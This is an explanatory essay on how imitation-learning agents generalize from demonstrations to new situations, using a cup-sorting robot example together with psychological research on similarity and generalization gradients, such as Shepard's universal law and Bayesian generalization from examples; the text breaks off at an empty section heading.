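# How similarity governs what an imitating agent does in new situations

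## Why demonstrations do not settle what to do in a new situation

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do from recorded examples of somebody else doing it. It suits tasks that people find easier to show than to specify. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things out and receives rewards for good results. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of reinforcement learning: somebody has to write the goal as a mathematical function, which is hard to do without leaving loopholes, and the agent has to experiment, which can be expensive or dangerous.

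An imitator, meaning an agent that learns from demonstrations, eventually meets a situation that nobody demonstrated. What it does there depends on which demonstrated situations it treats as similar. Psychologists study the same problem in animals and people, and call it generalization. Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) give an everyday example in *How do we generalize?*: after a stranger's German Shepherd bites you, you feel anxious around other large dogs but not around your neighbour's chihuahua. The chihuahua differs from the German Shepherd in its owner as well as its size, so the bite is as good evidence against strangers' dogs as against large dogs.

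Here, a demonstration is a recorded situation together with the action the demonstrator took in it. The most direct way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which fits a model to predict the action from the situation, much as an image classifier is fitted to predict a label from a photograph. An engineer collects demonstrations, chooses a type of model (such as a neural network) and a loss that measures how far the model's actions are from the demonstrated ones, and adjusts the model until the loss is small. The fitted model is called a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. For policies that output probabilities, *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual loss as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated action. This loss is zero when the policy gives every demonstrated action a probability of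 one, and it grows as those probabilities fall. The average includes only demonstrated situations.

### Two cups and a third

Suppose a person shows a robot that a small red cup goes on the left shelf and a large blue cup goes on the right shelf. The robot then finds a small blue cup on the table.

An agent sees a large blue cup placed on the right shelf and a small red cup placed on the left, and must then place a small blue cup. Sorting by colour would put it on the right, while sorting by size would put it on the left. Both rules reproduce the two demonstrations perfectly, so both have a loss of zero. Two colours and two sizes make four kinds of cup, so with two shelves there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. The demonstrations rule out twelve. Of the remaining four, one sorts by colour, one sorts by size, one puts a cup on the right only if it is both large and blue, and one puts a cup on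 the left only if it is both small and red. Two of these four policies put the small blue cup on the left and two put it on the right.

The same count applies to problems of any size. *7.6 Limitations*, a section of an artificial intelligence textbook, states that n training examples fix n entries in the table of possible answers and leave the others free to take any value. Learning therefore needs a bias, meaning a preference among functions that does not come from the data. The most common bias favours the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In the cup example, this bias rules out the two "both" rules but does not decide between colour and size, which look equally simple. What counts as simple also depends on the language used to write the hypotheses.

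More demonstrations help. Showing the robot what to do with the small blue cup would settle where small blue cups go, but cups also differ in their handles, materials and contents, and they stand in different places at different times of day. Twenty yes-or-no features make 1,048,576 kinds of situation, so a thousand demonstrations, each of a different kind, would leave 1,047,576 kinds without a demonstration.

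Colour and size are hard to separate here because they vary together. A feature that varies freely causes a different problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table, concentrating on keeping the cup upright, while the distance to a nearby laptop changes from one demonstration to the next. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have had too much else to think about. In the paper's model, each feature's effect on the demonstrations depends on how much the person values it multiplied by how reliably the person attended to it. If the product is near zero, either number could be small, and the recordings fit both explanations equally well.

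Their remedy is to have the robot find the features that varied suspiciously widely and ask for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, this recovered what people wanted better than asking random questions did. But the robot starts with a list of candidate features and a language model's judgement of which ones are likely to matter, so the choice to ask about the laptop and not the colour of the tablecloth has already been made.

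Learning the demonstrator's goal instead of the actions helps in new situations but has a related difficulty. Gammelli and colleagues compare two robots that learn to drive across a city from an expert's routes. One copies the turns and fails at an intersection the expert never visited. The other infers that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, so it can continue from there. But many different goals explain the same routes (even a driver with no preferences could have produced them), and the robot could infer this preference only because speed limits and stop signs were among the features it considered.

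### The metric and how to see it

Whatever leads the learner to choose one shelf over the other acts as a similarity metric, which is an explicit or implicit rule for judging how near two situations are to each other. The small blue cup is nearer to the large blue one if colour counts more, and nearer to the small red one if size counts more. Psychologists use the term "attention weights" for the numbers that set how much each feature counts.

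Researchers cannot observe the metric of a pigeon or a person directly, so they infer it from behaviour. They use the results to construct a psychological space, a map of stimuli in which distances depend on how often a subject confuses the stimuli, how similar it rates them, or how much it generalizes between them. A generalization gradient shows how strongly a subject gives a trained response to stimuli at increasing distances from the trained one. Many of these experiments use two training stimuli, called S+ and S−, and reward a response only when S+ is present. In the cup example, the small red cup roughly corresponds to S+ for the action "left" and the large blue cup to S−, although the robot receives no rewards.

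Researchers can look inside a neural network to measure the similarity of two inputs. An embedding is the list of numbers the network uses to represent an input, so they can compute the distance between two inputs from their embeddings. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. For a trained network, it measures how much learning on one input changes the output on the other.

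The two demonstrations support "red goes left" and "small goes left" equally, so a learner that relies on a rule instead of similarity still has to choose between them. A rule, once chosen, can extend to situations that don't resemble the demonstrations. Taylor and colleagues discuss experiments by Casale and colleagues (2012), who taught people to sort stimuli into two categories and then tested them on stimuli from an untrained region, divided by the same boundary. People carried the boundary over to the new region only when it was easy to put into words.

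### Goodman's complaint and a reply

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity", an essay from the early 1970s, that we say almost nothing when we call two things similar. His central argument, which appears in French in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), counts the properties that things share. It treats a property as a class of things, so having the property means belonging to the class. In a world of three cups, any two are both members of exactly two classes: the class of just those two and the class of all three. In a world of n things, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. The small blue cup therefore shares as many properties with the small red cup as it does with the large blue one or with the Moon.

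Goodman agrees that it is better to count only the important properties, which would exclude most of these classes, but he observes that importance depends on who is comparing and why. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the suitcases, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owner about where they are going. Or suppose two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds bright red liquid. The two colourless ones look most alike. But if the first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with vegetable dye, the first and third are more alike to a thirsty person.

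Goodman applies the point to prediction as well. Wherever the next measurement on a graph falls, some curve runs through it and all the earlier points, so the future will resemble the past in some respect whatever happens. Likewise, whichever shelf the robot uses, it will continue the demonstrations in some respect. Once somebody names the respect, Goodman thinks, the word "similar" adds nothing, since "similar in being blue" just means that both are blue. The phrase "is similar to" is, in his words, "little more than a blank to be filled".

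In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) agree with Goodman that similarity is flexible but deny that it is arbitrary, because context and task determine in regular ways which respects count. People judge a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when the context is pets than when no context is given. In an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, people chose the country most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. This was during the Cold War, so the options divided naturally by political system when Poland was included and by geography when Norway replaced it. Medin and colleagues argue that the act of comparison also does much to determine which respects count, since each of the two things affects which features of the other come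 to mind and which parts people match up. They add that Goodman's account leaves out how people combine several respects into one overall judgement, which is a large part of what a similarity metric does.

This account seems right for people, though its proponents concede that when goals and theories determine similarity, the explanation should be credited to those goals and theories. It is less reassuring for imitating agents, because a person standing at the table can see that the left shelf already holds only red cups, while a behaviour-cloning model has only its recorded situations and actions. Context can fix the respects for the model only if it reaches the model through sensors, earlier training or a designer's choices. Tversky's result is also a reason to consider which demonstrations go together in a set, since replacing one country changed which of the others looked alike.

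### Three questions about a metric

Saying that an imitator generalizes well can mean different things, and the cup example helps to separate them. Suppose the owner shelves cups by colour because the red ones belong to a guest with an allergy, but the robot's network groups cups by size and puts the small blue cup on the left.

Which similarity metric the imitator has is a question of fact that testing can answer. A test with the small blue cup and a large red one would be enough to show whether it judges similarity by colour or by size.

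Which similarity metric would make the imitator succeed depends on how we score success. If the score counts cups that reach a shelf unbroken, and large cups tend to fall off the narrow left shelf, then judging similarity by size gets the top score.

The demonstrator here would judge similarity by colour, and the owner will be unhappy to find a blue cup among the guest's, whatever the score. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) argues that imitation methods usually skip the question of which metric the demonstrator would endorse. The human acts on one representation of what matters in the scene and the robot on another, and copying the actions works only if the robot's representation contains the human's or makes it easy to recover. The paper calls it unreasonable to assume that the two will match by themselves. It proposes a measure of the match that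 rewards a robot's representation if a simple linear transformation brings it close to the human's. The measure penalizes every extra dimension, because extra dimensions leave room for shortcuts, which are features that predict the action in the demonstrations without being the reason for it.

Asking people what looks similar does not quite show what they would endorse either. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment by Lance Rips in which people imagined a round object three inches across. They judged it more similar to a quarter than to a pizza, but more likely to be a pizza, presumably because pizzas, unlike quarters, vary in size. An owner might likewise find the small blue cup more like the small red one and still want the blue cup on the right.

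### Errors that lead off the demonstrated path

The small blue cup was new because somebody put it there, but a cloned policy also creates new situations through its own actions. If its gripper closes slightly off centre, the cup tilts, and the camera shows a view that appears in no demonstration because the demonstrator never fumbled. The policy still has to choose an action, using whatever similarity it finds between this view and the recorded ones. If it chooses badly, the next view is even less like those in the demonstrations. Engineers call the mismatch between the situations in training and those in use covariate shift.

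Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is on the demonstrated path and, in the worst case, gets every later step wrong once it leaves that path. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then at most about εT²/2. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is about 50 wrong steps, compared with about one for a policy that always recovers at once. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) gives the same quadratic growth as the worst case for behaviour cloning. In robot control, error can grow even faster. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that it can double with every step even when the policy meets a standard bound on its training error.

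The classic remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and tested on a car-racing game and Super Mario Bros. The learner acts, an expert labels the situations it reached with the right actions, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Under suitable assumptions, the worst-case total error then grows in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task. DAgger turns unfamiliar situations into demonstrated ones, so it requires an expert who is available during training, and it does not help with a small blue cup that never appears during training.

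How much drift hurts in practice is less clear than the bounds suggest. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examines how a robot's success depends on the number of actions it carries out before looking again. Measures against compounding errors moved the best number of actions only modestly towards one, when they should have moved it sharply if those errors were the main influence. The errors played a significant role only with the smallest training set, of 100 demonstrations. With so few, a robot that strays is more likely to end up far from anything in the recordings, where its choice of action depends most on its metric.

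## How responding weakens with distance from a trained case

A similarity metric gives the distance between a new situation and a demonstrated one, but not how much of the demonstrated behaviour should carry over at that distance. A robot that has learned to put a large blue cup on the right shelf could treat a slightly smaller cup the same way, act on it with a little less confidence, or treat it as completely unfamiliar. Psychologists have measured how the strength of animals' responses varies with this distance, and they call the relation a generalization gradient.

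### Pigeons and coloured light

Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish reported the classic measurement in their 1956 paper "Discriminability and Stimulus Generalization". They trained pigeons to peck at a small disc lit from behind with light of a single wavelength. Different groups learned with light of 530, 550, 580 or 600 nanometres, a range that people see as green through yellow to orange. Pecking brought food only occasionally and at irregular intervals, because pigeons trained this way keep pecking long after the food stops.

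Guttman and Kalish tested each bird on eleven wavelengths, including the trained one, showing them repeatedly in shuffled order and giving no food. Rewarding pecks at a new colour would have trained the birds on that colour, and rewarding pecks only at the trained colour would have taught them to tell it from the others. The birds pecked most at or very near the trained wavelength and less at wavelengths further away on either side, with few pecks about 40 nanometres away. The summary of *Experiments in Discrimination* (1958), their Scientific American article for general readers, describes a rate of pecking that declines in proportion to the difference in wavelength. On a graph, however, the decline is steep near the peak and levels off further out.

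Guttman and Kalish wanted to test whether a pigeon trained at 550 nanometres pecks at 560 because it cannot tell the two apart. If so, the gradient should be wide in the parts of the spectrum where pigeons distinguish colours poorly and narrow where they distinguish them well. Hamilton and Coleman had found in 1933 that pigeons' colour discrimination varied a good deal across the spectrum, and the four training wavelengths sampled both good and bad regions. The four gradients nevertheless had much the same shape and width. This suggests that the birds were pecking at colours they could distinguish from the training colour, though the argument depends on the accuracy of the older measurements.

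In *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, the American psychologist Roger Shepard (1994) describes all generalization as a decision that two things, however easy to distinguish, are similar enough to be of the same kind and so to have the same consequences. For example, an animal can treat both red and green apples as food without confusing them.

### A space built from confusions

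Wavelength is a poor measure of the distance between colors. Violet and red lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, yet people generalize more between them than between either one and green. People also generalize more between two rectangles oriented 90 degrees apart than between two oriented slightly less than 90 degrees apart. No curve that falls steadily as the physical difference grows can fit such data.

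Shepard's solution was to work out the distances from the behaviour. The experimenter first records, for every pair of stimuli a and b, the probability p(a,b) that a subject responds to a with the response it learned for b. A single number for each pair then comes from the formula

g(a,b) = √[ p(a,b) · p(b,a) / ( p(a,a) · p(b,b) ) ].

Suppose a subject responds to stimulus *a* correctly on 80% of trials and as if it were *b* on 20%, and responds to *b* correctly on 70% of trials and as if it were *a* on 30%. Then *g* between *a* and *b* is √(0.06/0.56), or about 0.33. Dividing by the correct response rates makes *g* equal 1 between any stimulus and itself.

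Next, multidimensional scaling places the stimuli as points in a space with as few dimensions as possible, so that pairs with a higher g lie closer together. It uses only the rank order of the g values, so it makes g fall with distance without determining the shape of the curve. The experimenter can find that shape by plotting g against distance.

When Shepard did this with Guttman and Kalish's pigeons, the points lay close to the curve g = exp(−d/k), where d is the distance and k is a single adjustable number that sets the unit of distance. With k equal to one, g is 37% at a distance of one, 14% at two and 5% at three, so it shrinks by the same factor with each step. Gösta Ekman's data on human judgements of 14 spectral colours gave the same kind of curve. In those data the colours also formed a ring much like Newton's colour circle, with violet curving back towards red. The pigeon data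 covered too short a stretch of the spectrum to show a ring.

Shepard called the exponential curve a universal law of generalization. *The generalized universal law of generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2003) lists supporting data that include people's confusions between speech sounds and between circles of different sizes. Cheng (2000), in *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, found exponential gradients in bees for the distance and direction of a landmark.

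The exponential law can be tested even though the space is built from the same behaviour it describes, because the law limits which values of g can occur together. Suppose stimuli A, B and C are equally spaced on a straight line, with a g of 0.6 between neighbours. C is twice as far from A as B is, so under the law g between A and C is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the line bends at B, A and C are closer together and g is higher. It can't be lower than 0.36, because the direct distance from A to C can't exceed the distance by way of B. A g of 0.13 between A and C would therefore violate the law.

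### Why the curve might be exponential

Shepard also derived the curve from what an ideal learner should expect. Suppose a bird falls ill after eating a berry 10 millimetres across. Berries of the poisonous kind come in a range of sizes, and the bird knows only that this range, which Shepard calls a consequential region, includes 10 millimetres. To judge whether a 13-millimetre berry is also poisonous, the bird must estimate how likely the range is to include that size.

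If the region is 10 millimetres long and contains the first berry, its lower end lies somewhere between 0 and 10, and the bird has no reason to favour one position over another. The region reaches the 13-millimetre berry only if its lower end is at 3 or above, which has a probability of 7/10. In general, a region of length s that contains the trained point also contains a point at distance d with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d exceeds s.

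The bird doesn't know s, so it has to average over the possible lengths. If it knows only that regions have an average length of μ, the assumption that adds the least information (the "maximum-entropy" distribution) gives the lengths the density (1/μ)exp(−s/μ). But a long region is more likely than a short one to contain the berry the bird happened to eat, in proportion to its length. The regions that do contain it therefore have lengths with the density (s/μ²)exp(−s/μ). Averaging 1 − d/s over these lengths gives

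g(d) = ∫ (1 − d/s)(s/μ²) exp(−s/μ) ds = (1/μ²) ∫ (s − d) exp(−s/μ) ds,

with both integrals running from d to infinity. Substituting u = s − d brings a factor of exp(−d/μ) outside the integral. What remains is (1/μ²) times the integral of u·exp(−u/μ) from zero to infinity, which equals one. So g(d) = exp(−d/μ) exactly. If μ is 3 millimetres, the bird should give the 13-millimetre berry a 37% chance of being poisonous.

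Other assumptions about the lengths make little difference. Shepard reports that any reasonable choice gives an approximately exponential curve, and that any choice with a finite average gives a curve that falls fastest at the start. In the formula, the probability for a region of fixed length falls in a straight line to zero and stays there. An average of many such lines never curves downwards, so the peak is always sharp.

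A simple neural network can carry out the same calculation. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, simulated one with 20 input units, each standing for a stimulus such as a tone of a certain pitch. Further layers contained units that responded to increasingly wide ranges of inputs, and the connections to these units were exponentially weaker the wider the range. Rewarding a response to one tone strengthened the response's links with every unit whose range included that tone. A neighbouring tone then produced the response through the units that responded to both tones. The response fell off exponentially with distance from the trained tone, and further training raised the whole curve without changing its shape.

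The derivation covers one trained stimulus and one new one. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) extended it to several examples. The derivation also assumes that the regions have the same average length throughout the space. Shepard expects this on evolutionary grounds. Animals whose inner scales stretched some kinds and squeezed others would generalize too little in some directions and too much in others, and they would lose out to animals with better scales.

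### Distance along two dimensions

Berries and cups differ in more than one way, so a learner also has to combine the differences. City-block distance adds them up, like the length of a walk along a grid of streets. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of their squares.

City-block distance tends to fit people's behaviour when the dimensions are separable, so that people can easily attend to one and ignore the other, as with the size and colour of a shape. Euclidean distance tends to fit when the dimensions are integral, so that people perceive them together, as with the brightness and saturation of a colour.

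Shepard attributes the difference to the shapes of the consequential regions. Suppose each kind of berry covers a rectangle of sizes and colours, and the rectangle's length on one dimension is unrelated to its length on the other. Then the chance that the rectangle includes a new berry is the product of the chances on each dimension. Since exp(−x/μ) × exp(−y/μ) = exp(−(x + y)/μ), the differences in size (x) and colour (y) add up, as in city-block distance. If kinds that vary widely on one dimension also tend to vary widely on the other, the points with equal generalization form a shape closer to an ellipse, as Euclidean distance requires.

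The choice of distance measure can change what an imitator does. Suppose the demonstrated small red cup and large blue cup lie 8 units apart in size and 3 in colour. A new cup differs from the red one by 3 units in size and 3 in colour, and from the blue one by 5 units in size and none in colour. By city-block distance, the new cup is 6 from the red cup and 5 from the blue one, so the imitator puts it on the right-hand shelf with the blue cup. By Euclidean distance, it is about 4.2 from the red cup and still 5 from the blue one, so the imitator puts it on the left-hand shelf with the red cup.

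Exponential decay also applies to yes-or-no features, such as whether a cup has a handle. The distance between two things is then the total weight of the features on which they differ, and each extra difference reduces generalization by a fixed factor.

### Six hundred thousand judgements

Most of Shepard's evidence concerned small sets of simple stimuli. Chater, Vitányi and Stewart also point out in *Universal generalization and universal inter-item confusability* that the data mainly recorded how often subjects confused one item with another, while the theory concerns inferences from one item to another. People can make such inferences without confusing the items. For example, someone who learns that humans have spleens may suspect that goldfish have them too.

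Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on 605,019 judgements of photographs, using 120 pictures each of animals, fruits and vegetables. An earlier project had collected 214,200 of these judgements, which were ratings of how similar two pictures were. Marjieh and colleagues collected the other 390,819 by asking 2,406 people in the United States how likely it was that the animal in one picture had a certain enzyme if the animal in the other had it. The enzyme was fictitious, so nobody could look up or remember the answer.

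They scaled each set of judgements into a four-dimensional space and fitted several curves to the relation between distance and judgement. For the similarity ratings, an exponential explained 85% of the variance for animals, 58% for fruits and 65% for vegetables, compared with 78%, 44% and 51% for a straight line. For the enzyme question, the exponential explained 52%, 32% and 20%, only about two percentage points more than the straight line. Much of the unexplained variance was noise in the ratings. After they corrected for it, the correlation between the exponential and the data averaged 0.96.

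This is good evidence that the curve falls steeply and then flattens, but weaker evidence that it is exactly exponential. A quadratic curve fit about as well, and a much more flexible curve hardly improved on either. The fitted exponential also included an added constant, so it could level off above zero. For vegetables and the enzyme question it levelled off at about 0.38, partly because the conversion from ratings to probabilities turned a participant's average rating into roughly 0.5.

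People's judgements of similarity and their judgements about enzymes had a correlation of 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables. Some of that gap must come from noise, since the enzyme ratings for vegetables were especially unreliable. But people may also use different features to judge how alike two vegetables look than to guess what the vegetables contain.

### The cost of mistakes

Sims reached the exponential by a different route, which does not require natural kinds or consequential regions. Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, treats perception as a channel that can carry only a limited amount of information. The true stimulus is x, the perceived one is y, and each error has a cost L(x,y). Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes the channel that keeps the average cost as low as its capacity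 allows:

p(y given x) = q(y) · exp(s · L(x,y)) / Z(x).

Here q(y) is how often the channel produces y overall, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, and s is a negative number that depends on the capacity. Substituting these probabilities into Shepard's formula for g cancels every q and Z. If the loss L is the same for an error in either direction and zero for a correct perception, then g = exp(s · L(x,y)), an exponential function of the loss.

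Sims applied the theory to nine experiments, on stimuli that included tastes, colours, loudness and vibrations on the skin, and found a nearly perfect exponential in each. Since Sims estimated the costs from the subjects' confusions, the theory's other predictions are a better test. The theory predicts that the steepness of the curve depends on how much information gets through. In an old experiment, listeners identified consonants through six levels of white noise, and the slopes changed across the levels much as the theory predicted. In another, subjects judged the loudness of tones. The costs that Sims inferred were asymmetrical when subjects lost more points for overestimates than for underestimates, and symmetrical when the penalties were equal. Shepard's distances are always symmetrical, so they cannot explain the asymmetry.

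Sims also ran an identification experiment on JPEG, the image compression format, treating each change that compression made to a pixel as a confusion. This too gave an exponential curve. JPEG did not evolve by natural selection, so Shepard's evolutionary explanation is at least not the only possible one for such a curve.

However, Sims's result is exponential in cost, not necessarily in distance. If cost is the square of distance, so that doubling an error quadruples its cost, then exp(s · d²) is a Gaussian, or bell curve. JPEG's cost is squared error, so its curve would be bell-shaped if we plotted it against unsquared distance.

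*Examining gradients of generalization in RL agents*, a set of slides by Dsouza, provides limited, informal evidence from reinforcement learning agents. Dsouza trained agents to reach a coloured goal in simple simulated worlds and then changed the goal's colour. Performance fell along a "stretched exponential", exp(−(d/k)^β), which is Shepard's curve when β is 1 and a Gaussian when β is 2. Dsouza did not test the fit statistically. The pattern disappeared when the change made the task easier or harder. For example, agents trained to balance a long pole did better with shorter poles than agents trained on a short pole did with longer ones. Measuring an imitator's gradient by its success rate would likewise make it hard to separate the effect of distance from that of difficulty.

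### Rounded peaks

Many experimental gradients look more like a Gaussian than an exponential. *A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviews studies of insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. It distinguishes changes that rearrange a constant amount of stimulation, such as changing a light's wavelength, from changes that increase or decrease the amount, such as making the light brighter. For rearrangements, it concludes that Gaussian curves describe the data better than exponentials.

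The exponential and Gaussian curves differ both close to the trained case and far from it. At a distance of 0.1, the exponential, exp(−d), has fallen to 90%, while the Gaussian, exp(−d²), is still at 99%. At a distance of 3, the exponential is at 5% and the Gaussian at about 0.01%. An imitator with a Gaussian gradient would treat near copies of a demonstration as practically identical to it, and would be almost unaffected by a distant demonstration.

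Rearranging the points cannot turn a Gaussian into an exponential. If three stimuli are equally spaced and g is 0.6 between neighbours, a Gaussian gives 0.6⁴, or 0.13, between the outer two. With an exponential, that value cannot fall below 0.36, however the points are arranged. Shepard's derivation also cannot produce the Gaussian's rounded top, whatever lengths we assume for the regions.

Chater and Vitányi report Shepard's reply that the rounding comes from perception. When stimuli are hard to tell apart, the subject's impression of each one varies from trial to trial, and errors of measurement usually follow a Gaussian. Blurring an exponential in this way rounds off its peak. On this account, the pure exponential should appear when the stimuli are easy to distinguish and the judgement about kinds limits performance.

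The reply is plausible, and it predicts the shape of the curve's tails. Blurring hardly changes them, so they should still be straight lines on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, while those of a true Gaussian would bend downwards more and more steeply. But subjects respond so rarely in the tails that the two are hard to tell apart. The photograph data don't settle the matter, because Marjieh and colleagues did not fit a Gaussian and had few very similar pairs, which would show whether the peak is round.

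Staddon and Reid (1990), in *On the Dynamics of Generalization*, suggest that a single process could produce both the exponential and the Gaussian shapes. They simulated a row of units, each representing a narrow band of a dimension such as wavelength. Each unit's activation kept moving towards the average of its neighbours. While a stimulus was present, activation spread outwards from its unit in a roughly exponential peak. After the stimulus went off, the peak sank and rounded into a Gaussian. The shape found in an experiment would then depend on the delay before the test. Staddon and Reid acknowledge that their model covers only short-term memory, so it is of limited use in explaining the responses of pigeons that learned their colour over many sessions.

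### Louder and brighter

The curve looks different when the stimulus varies in intensity. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, describe an experiment by Huff, Sherman and Cohn (1975) on two groups of rats. One group was rewarded for responding to a noise of 78 decibels but not to one of 87, and the other was rewarded for responding to 87 but not to 78. Responding rose steadily from the unrewarded loudness to the rewarded one and kept rising beyond it, so the first group responded most to the quietest noise, while the second responded even more to noises louder than 87 decibels.

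Ghirlanda and Enquist argue that intensity poses a problem for any theory in which response depends only on distance from the trained stimulus. Under such a theory, any change to the stimulus should weaken the response in the absence of other experience. But responses often grow stronger when the stimulus is made more intense. Similarly, outside the laboratory, herring gulls generally preferred the lighter of two grey dummy eggs, and male grayling butterflies chased darker dummy females more often. Training with an unrewarded stimulus can displace the strongest response on other dimensions too, an effect called peak shift.

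Their alternative replaces distance with overlap, which is calculated from how strongly each stimulus activates each receptor in the sense organs. One multiplies the two stimuli's activations at each receptor and adds up the results. Suppose the trained stimulus activates two receptors at 0.5 each. Its overlap with itself is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Its overlap is 0.7 with a stronger stimulus that activates both receptors at 0.7, and 0.3 with a weaker one that activates both at 0.3, although both are equally far from the trained one. The stronger stimulus should therefore get more of a response than the trained one. Ghirlanda, in *Intensity generalisation*, adds that the difference between intensity and characteristics such as shape or pitch is already visible in how the sense organs react.

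This matters for an imitator because many features of a situation are amounts, such as the weight of a cup or the urgency of a request. If someone demonstrates lifting a heavy cup with two hands, an even heavier cup is less like the demonstrated one but needs two hands even more. An imitator whose response weakened with distance in every direction would be less likely to use two hands for the heavier cup.

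### Which space?

Even where the exponential fits well, it gives the response only once the distances are known. Shepard's method infers those distances from the subject's behaviour towards the same stimuli. Ghirlanda and Enquist object that this describes how the subject sees the stimuli but does not predict what the subject will do from the stimulation alone. An engineer needs that kind of prediction to know what a robot will do with a cup it has never seen.

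Researchers disagree about the right space for measuring distance, even for simple stimuli. Chater and Vitányi note that psychologists have argued since the nineteenth century about how physical intensity maps onto perceived intensity. Gustav Fechner proposed a logarithm and S. S. Stevens a power law. For complicated things, a list of coordinates may not be enough. A description of a bird has to record that the beak is yellow and the claws are orange, not just that yellow, orange, a beak and claws are all present.

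Chater and Vitányi propose a general measure of distance, the length of the shortest computer program that turns one item into the other, and prove that a version of Shepard's law holds for it. By this measure a photograph and its negative are almost identical, because a very short program can swap black and white, but they are far apart when compared pixel by pixel. Responding could fall off exponentially with either distance, as Shepard's law requires, yet a robot that learned from the photograph would treat the negative as familiar if it used program length and as almost entirely new if it compared pixels.

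## How several examples narrow or widen generalization

Shepard's derivation gives the chance that a new case shares a property with one known case. Demonstrators usually provide several cases, and the number of cases and how much they vary provide information that a single case lacks. In 2001, the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended the derivation to sets of examples, treating generalization as Bayesian inference, which revises the probabilities of rival hypotheses as evidence comes in.

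### Three cups in newspaper

Suppose a person moving house shows a robot which objects to wrap in newspaper, and all three demonstrations use cups. The house contains 100 objects, 10 of them cups. The robot then picks up a saucepan.

The robot begins with hypotheses, each a set of objects that might need wrapping. For simplicity, suppose there are only two: the 10 cups, or all 100 objects. Each hypothesis has a prior, its probability before any demonstration, of 50%.

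The likelihood is the probability of getting these examples if a hypothesis is true. If the person picks examples at random from the objects that need wrapping, each cup has a 1 in 10 chance of being picked under "cups" and a 1 in 100 chance under "everything". For three independent picks, the chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, so the demonstrations favour "cups" by 1,000 to 1. Three cups in a row would be unlikely if everything needed wrapping. In general, a hypothesis that covers |h| objects has a likelihood of 1/|h|ⁿ after n examples, or zero if it excludes any of the examples. Tenenbaum and Griffiths call the resulting advantage of small sets the size principle.

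The learner multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the revised probabilities. The probability that the saucepan needs wrapping is the total revised probability of the hypotheses that include it. Only "everything" does, so the probability is about 9% after one cup, 1% after two and 0.1% after three.

A strong prior can slow this down. If the robot had started with "everything" 50 times as likely as "cups", it would favour "cups" by only 20 to 1 after three cups.

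### How the examples were chosen

The factor of 1,000 depends on the assumption that the person picked the examples from the things that need wrapping, which Tenenbaum calls strong sampling. Suppose instead that a camera records the person packing whatever comes to hand, and the first three objects happen to be cups. The person would have picked up and wrapped the same cups under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the saucepan's probability stays at 50% however many cups the camera records. Shepard's derivation assumed this kind of selection, called weak sampling, which is why the bird in it gave extra weight to long ranges of berry sizes.

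So the same three recordings can justify wrapping only cups or leave the matter open, depending on how someone selected them. An imitator that mistakes a casual log for a lesson will generalize too narrowly. It may leave the wine glasses unwrapped because the camera was running only while the person emptied the cup shelf. The opposite mistake may make it generalize too widely and wrap the saucepans. A casual log can still narrow the rule, since it should eventually show the person packing something without newspaper.

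The usual loss in behaviour cloning doesn't include the probability that anyone would demonstrate a given situation, so it treats every data set as a casual log. The absence of saucepans from the demonstrations therefore has no effect on the loss. If a cloned policy wraps only cups, the preference must come from something else, such as the model's design or its earlier training.

### Spread and number

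Tenenbaum and Griffiths imagine a doctor who wants to know which levels of a hormone are healthy, on a scale from 0 to 100, and who has the levels of a few healthy patients. The hypotheses are now intervals on the scale. If the n examples span a distance r, an interval that is longer than r by d has a likelihood of

[r/(r + d)]ⁿ

relative to the shortest interval that fits.

Examples that vary more justify wider generalization. With patients at 30, 50 and 60, r is 30, and an interval 10 units longer has a relative likelihood of (30/40)³, or 42%. With patients at 58, 59 and 60, r is 2, and the relative likelihood is (2/12)³, or about 0.5%. More examples within the same range justify narrower generalization. If the patients span 52 to 60, the interval 10 units longer has a relative likelihood of 20% after two patients and 0.15% after eight. Under weak sampling, the relative likelihood would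 be 100% in all of these cases.

The calculation applies to each dimension separately when the dimensions are independent. If a person picks out three small cups to wrap, one red, one blue and one white, the learner should extend the rule to other colours but be cautious about larger cups. A demonstrator can therefore show that colour doesn't matter but size might, without showing what *not* to wrap, but only if the learner assumes that the demonstrator chose the examples to fit the rule.

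### From similarity to rules

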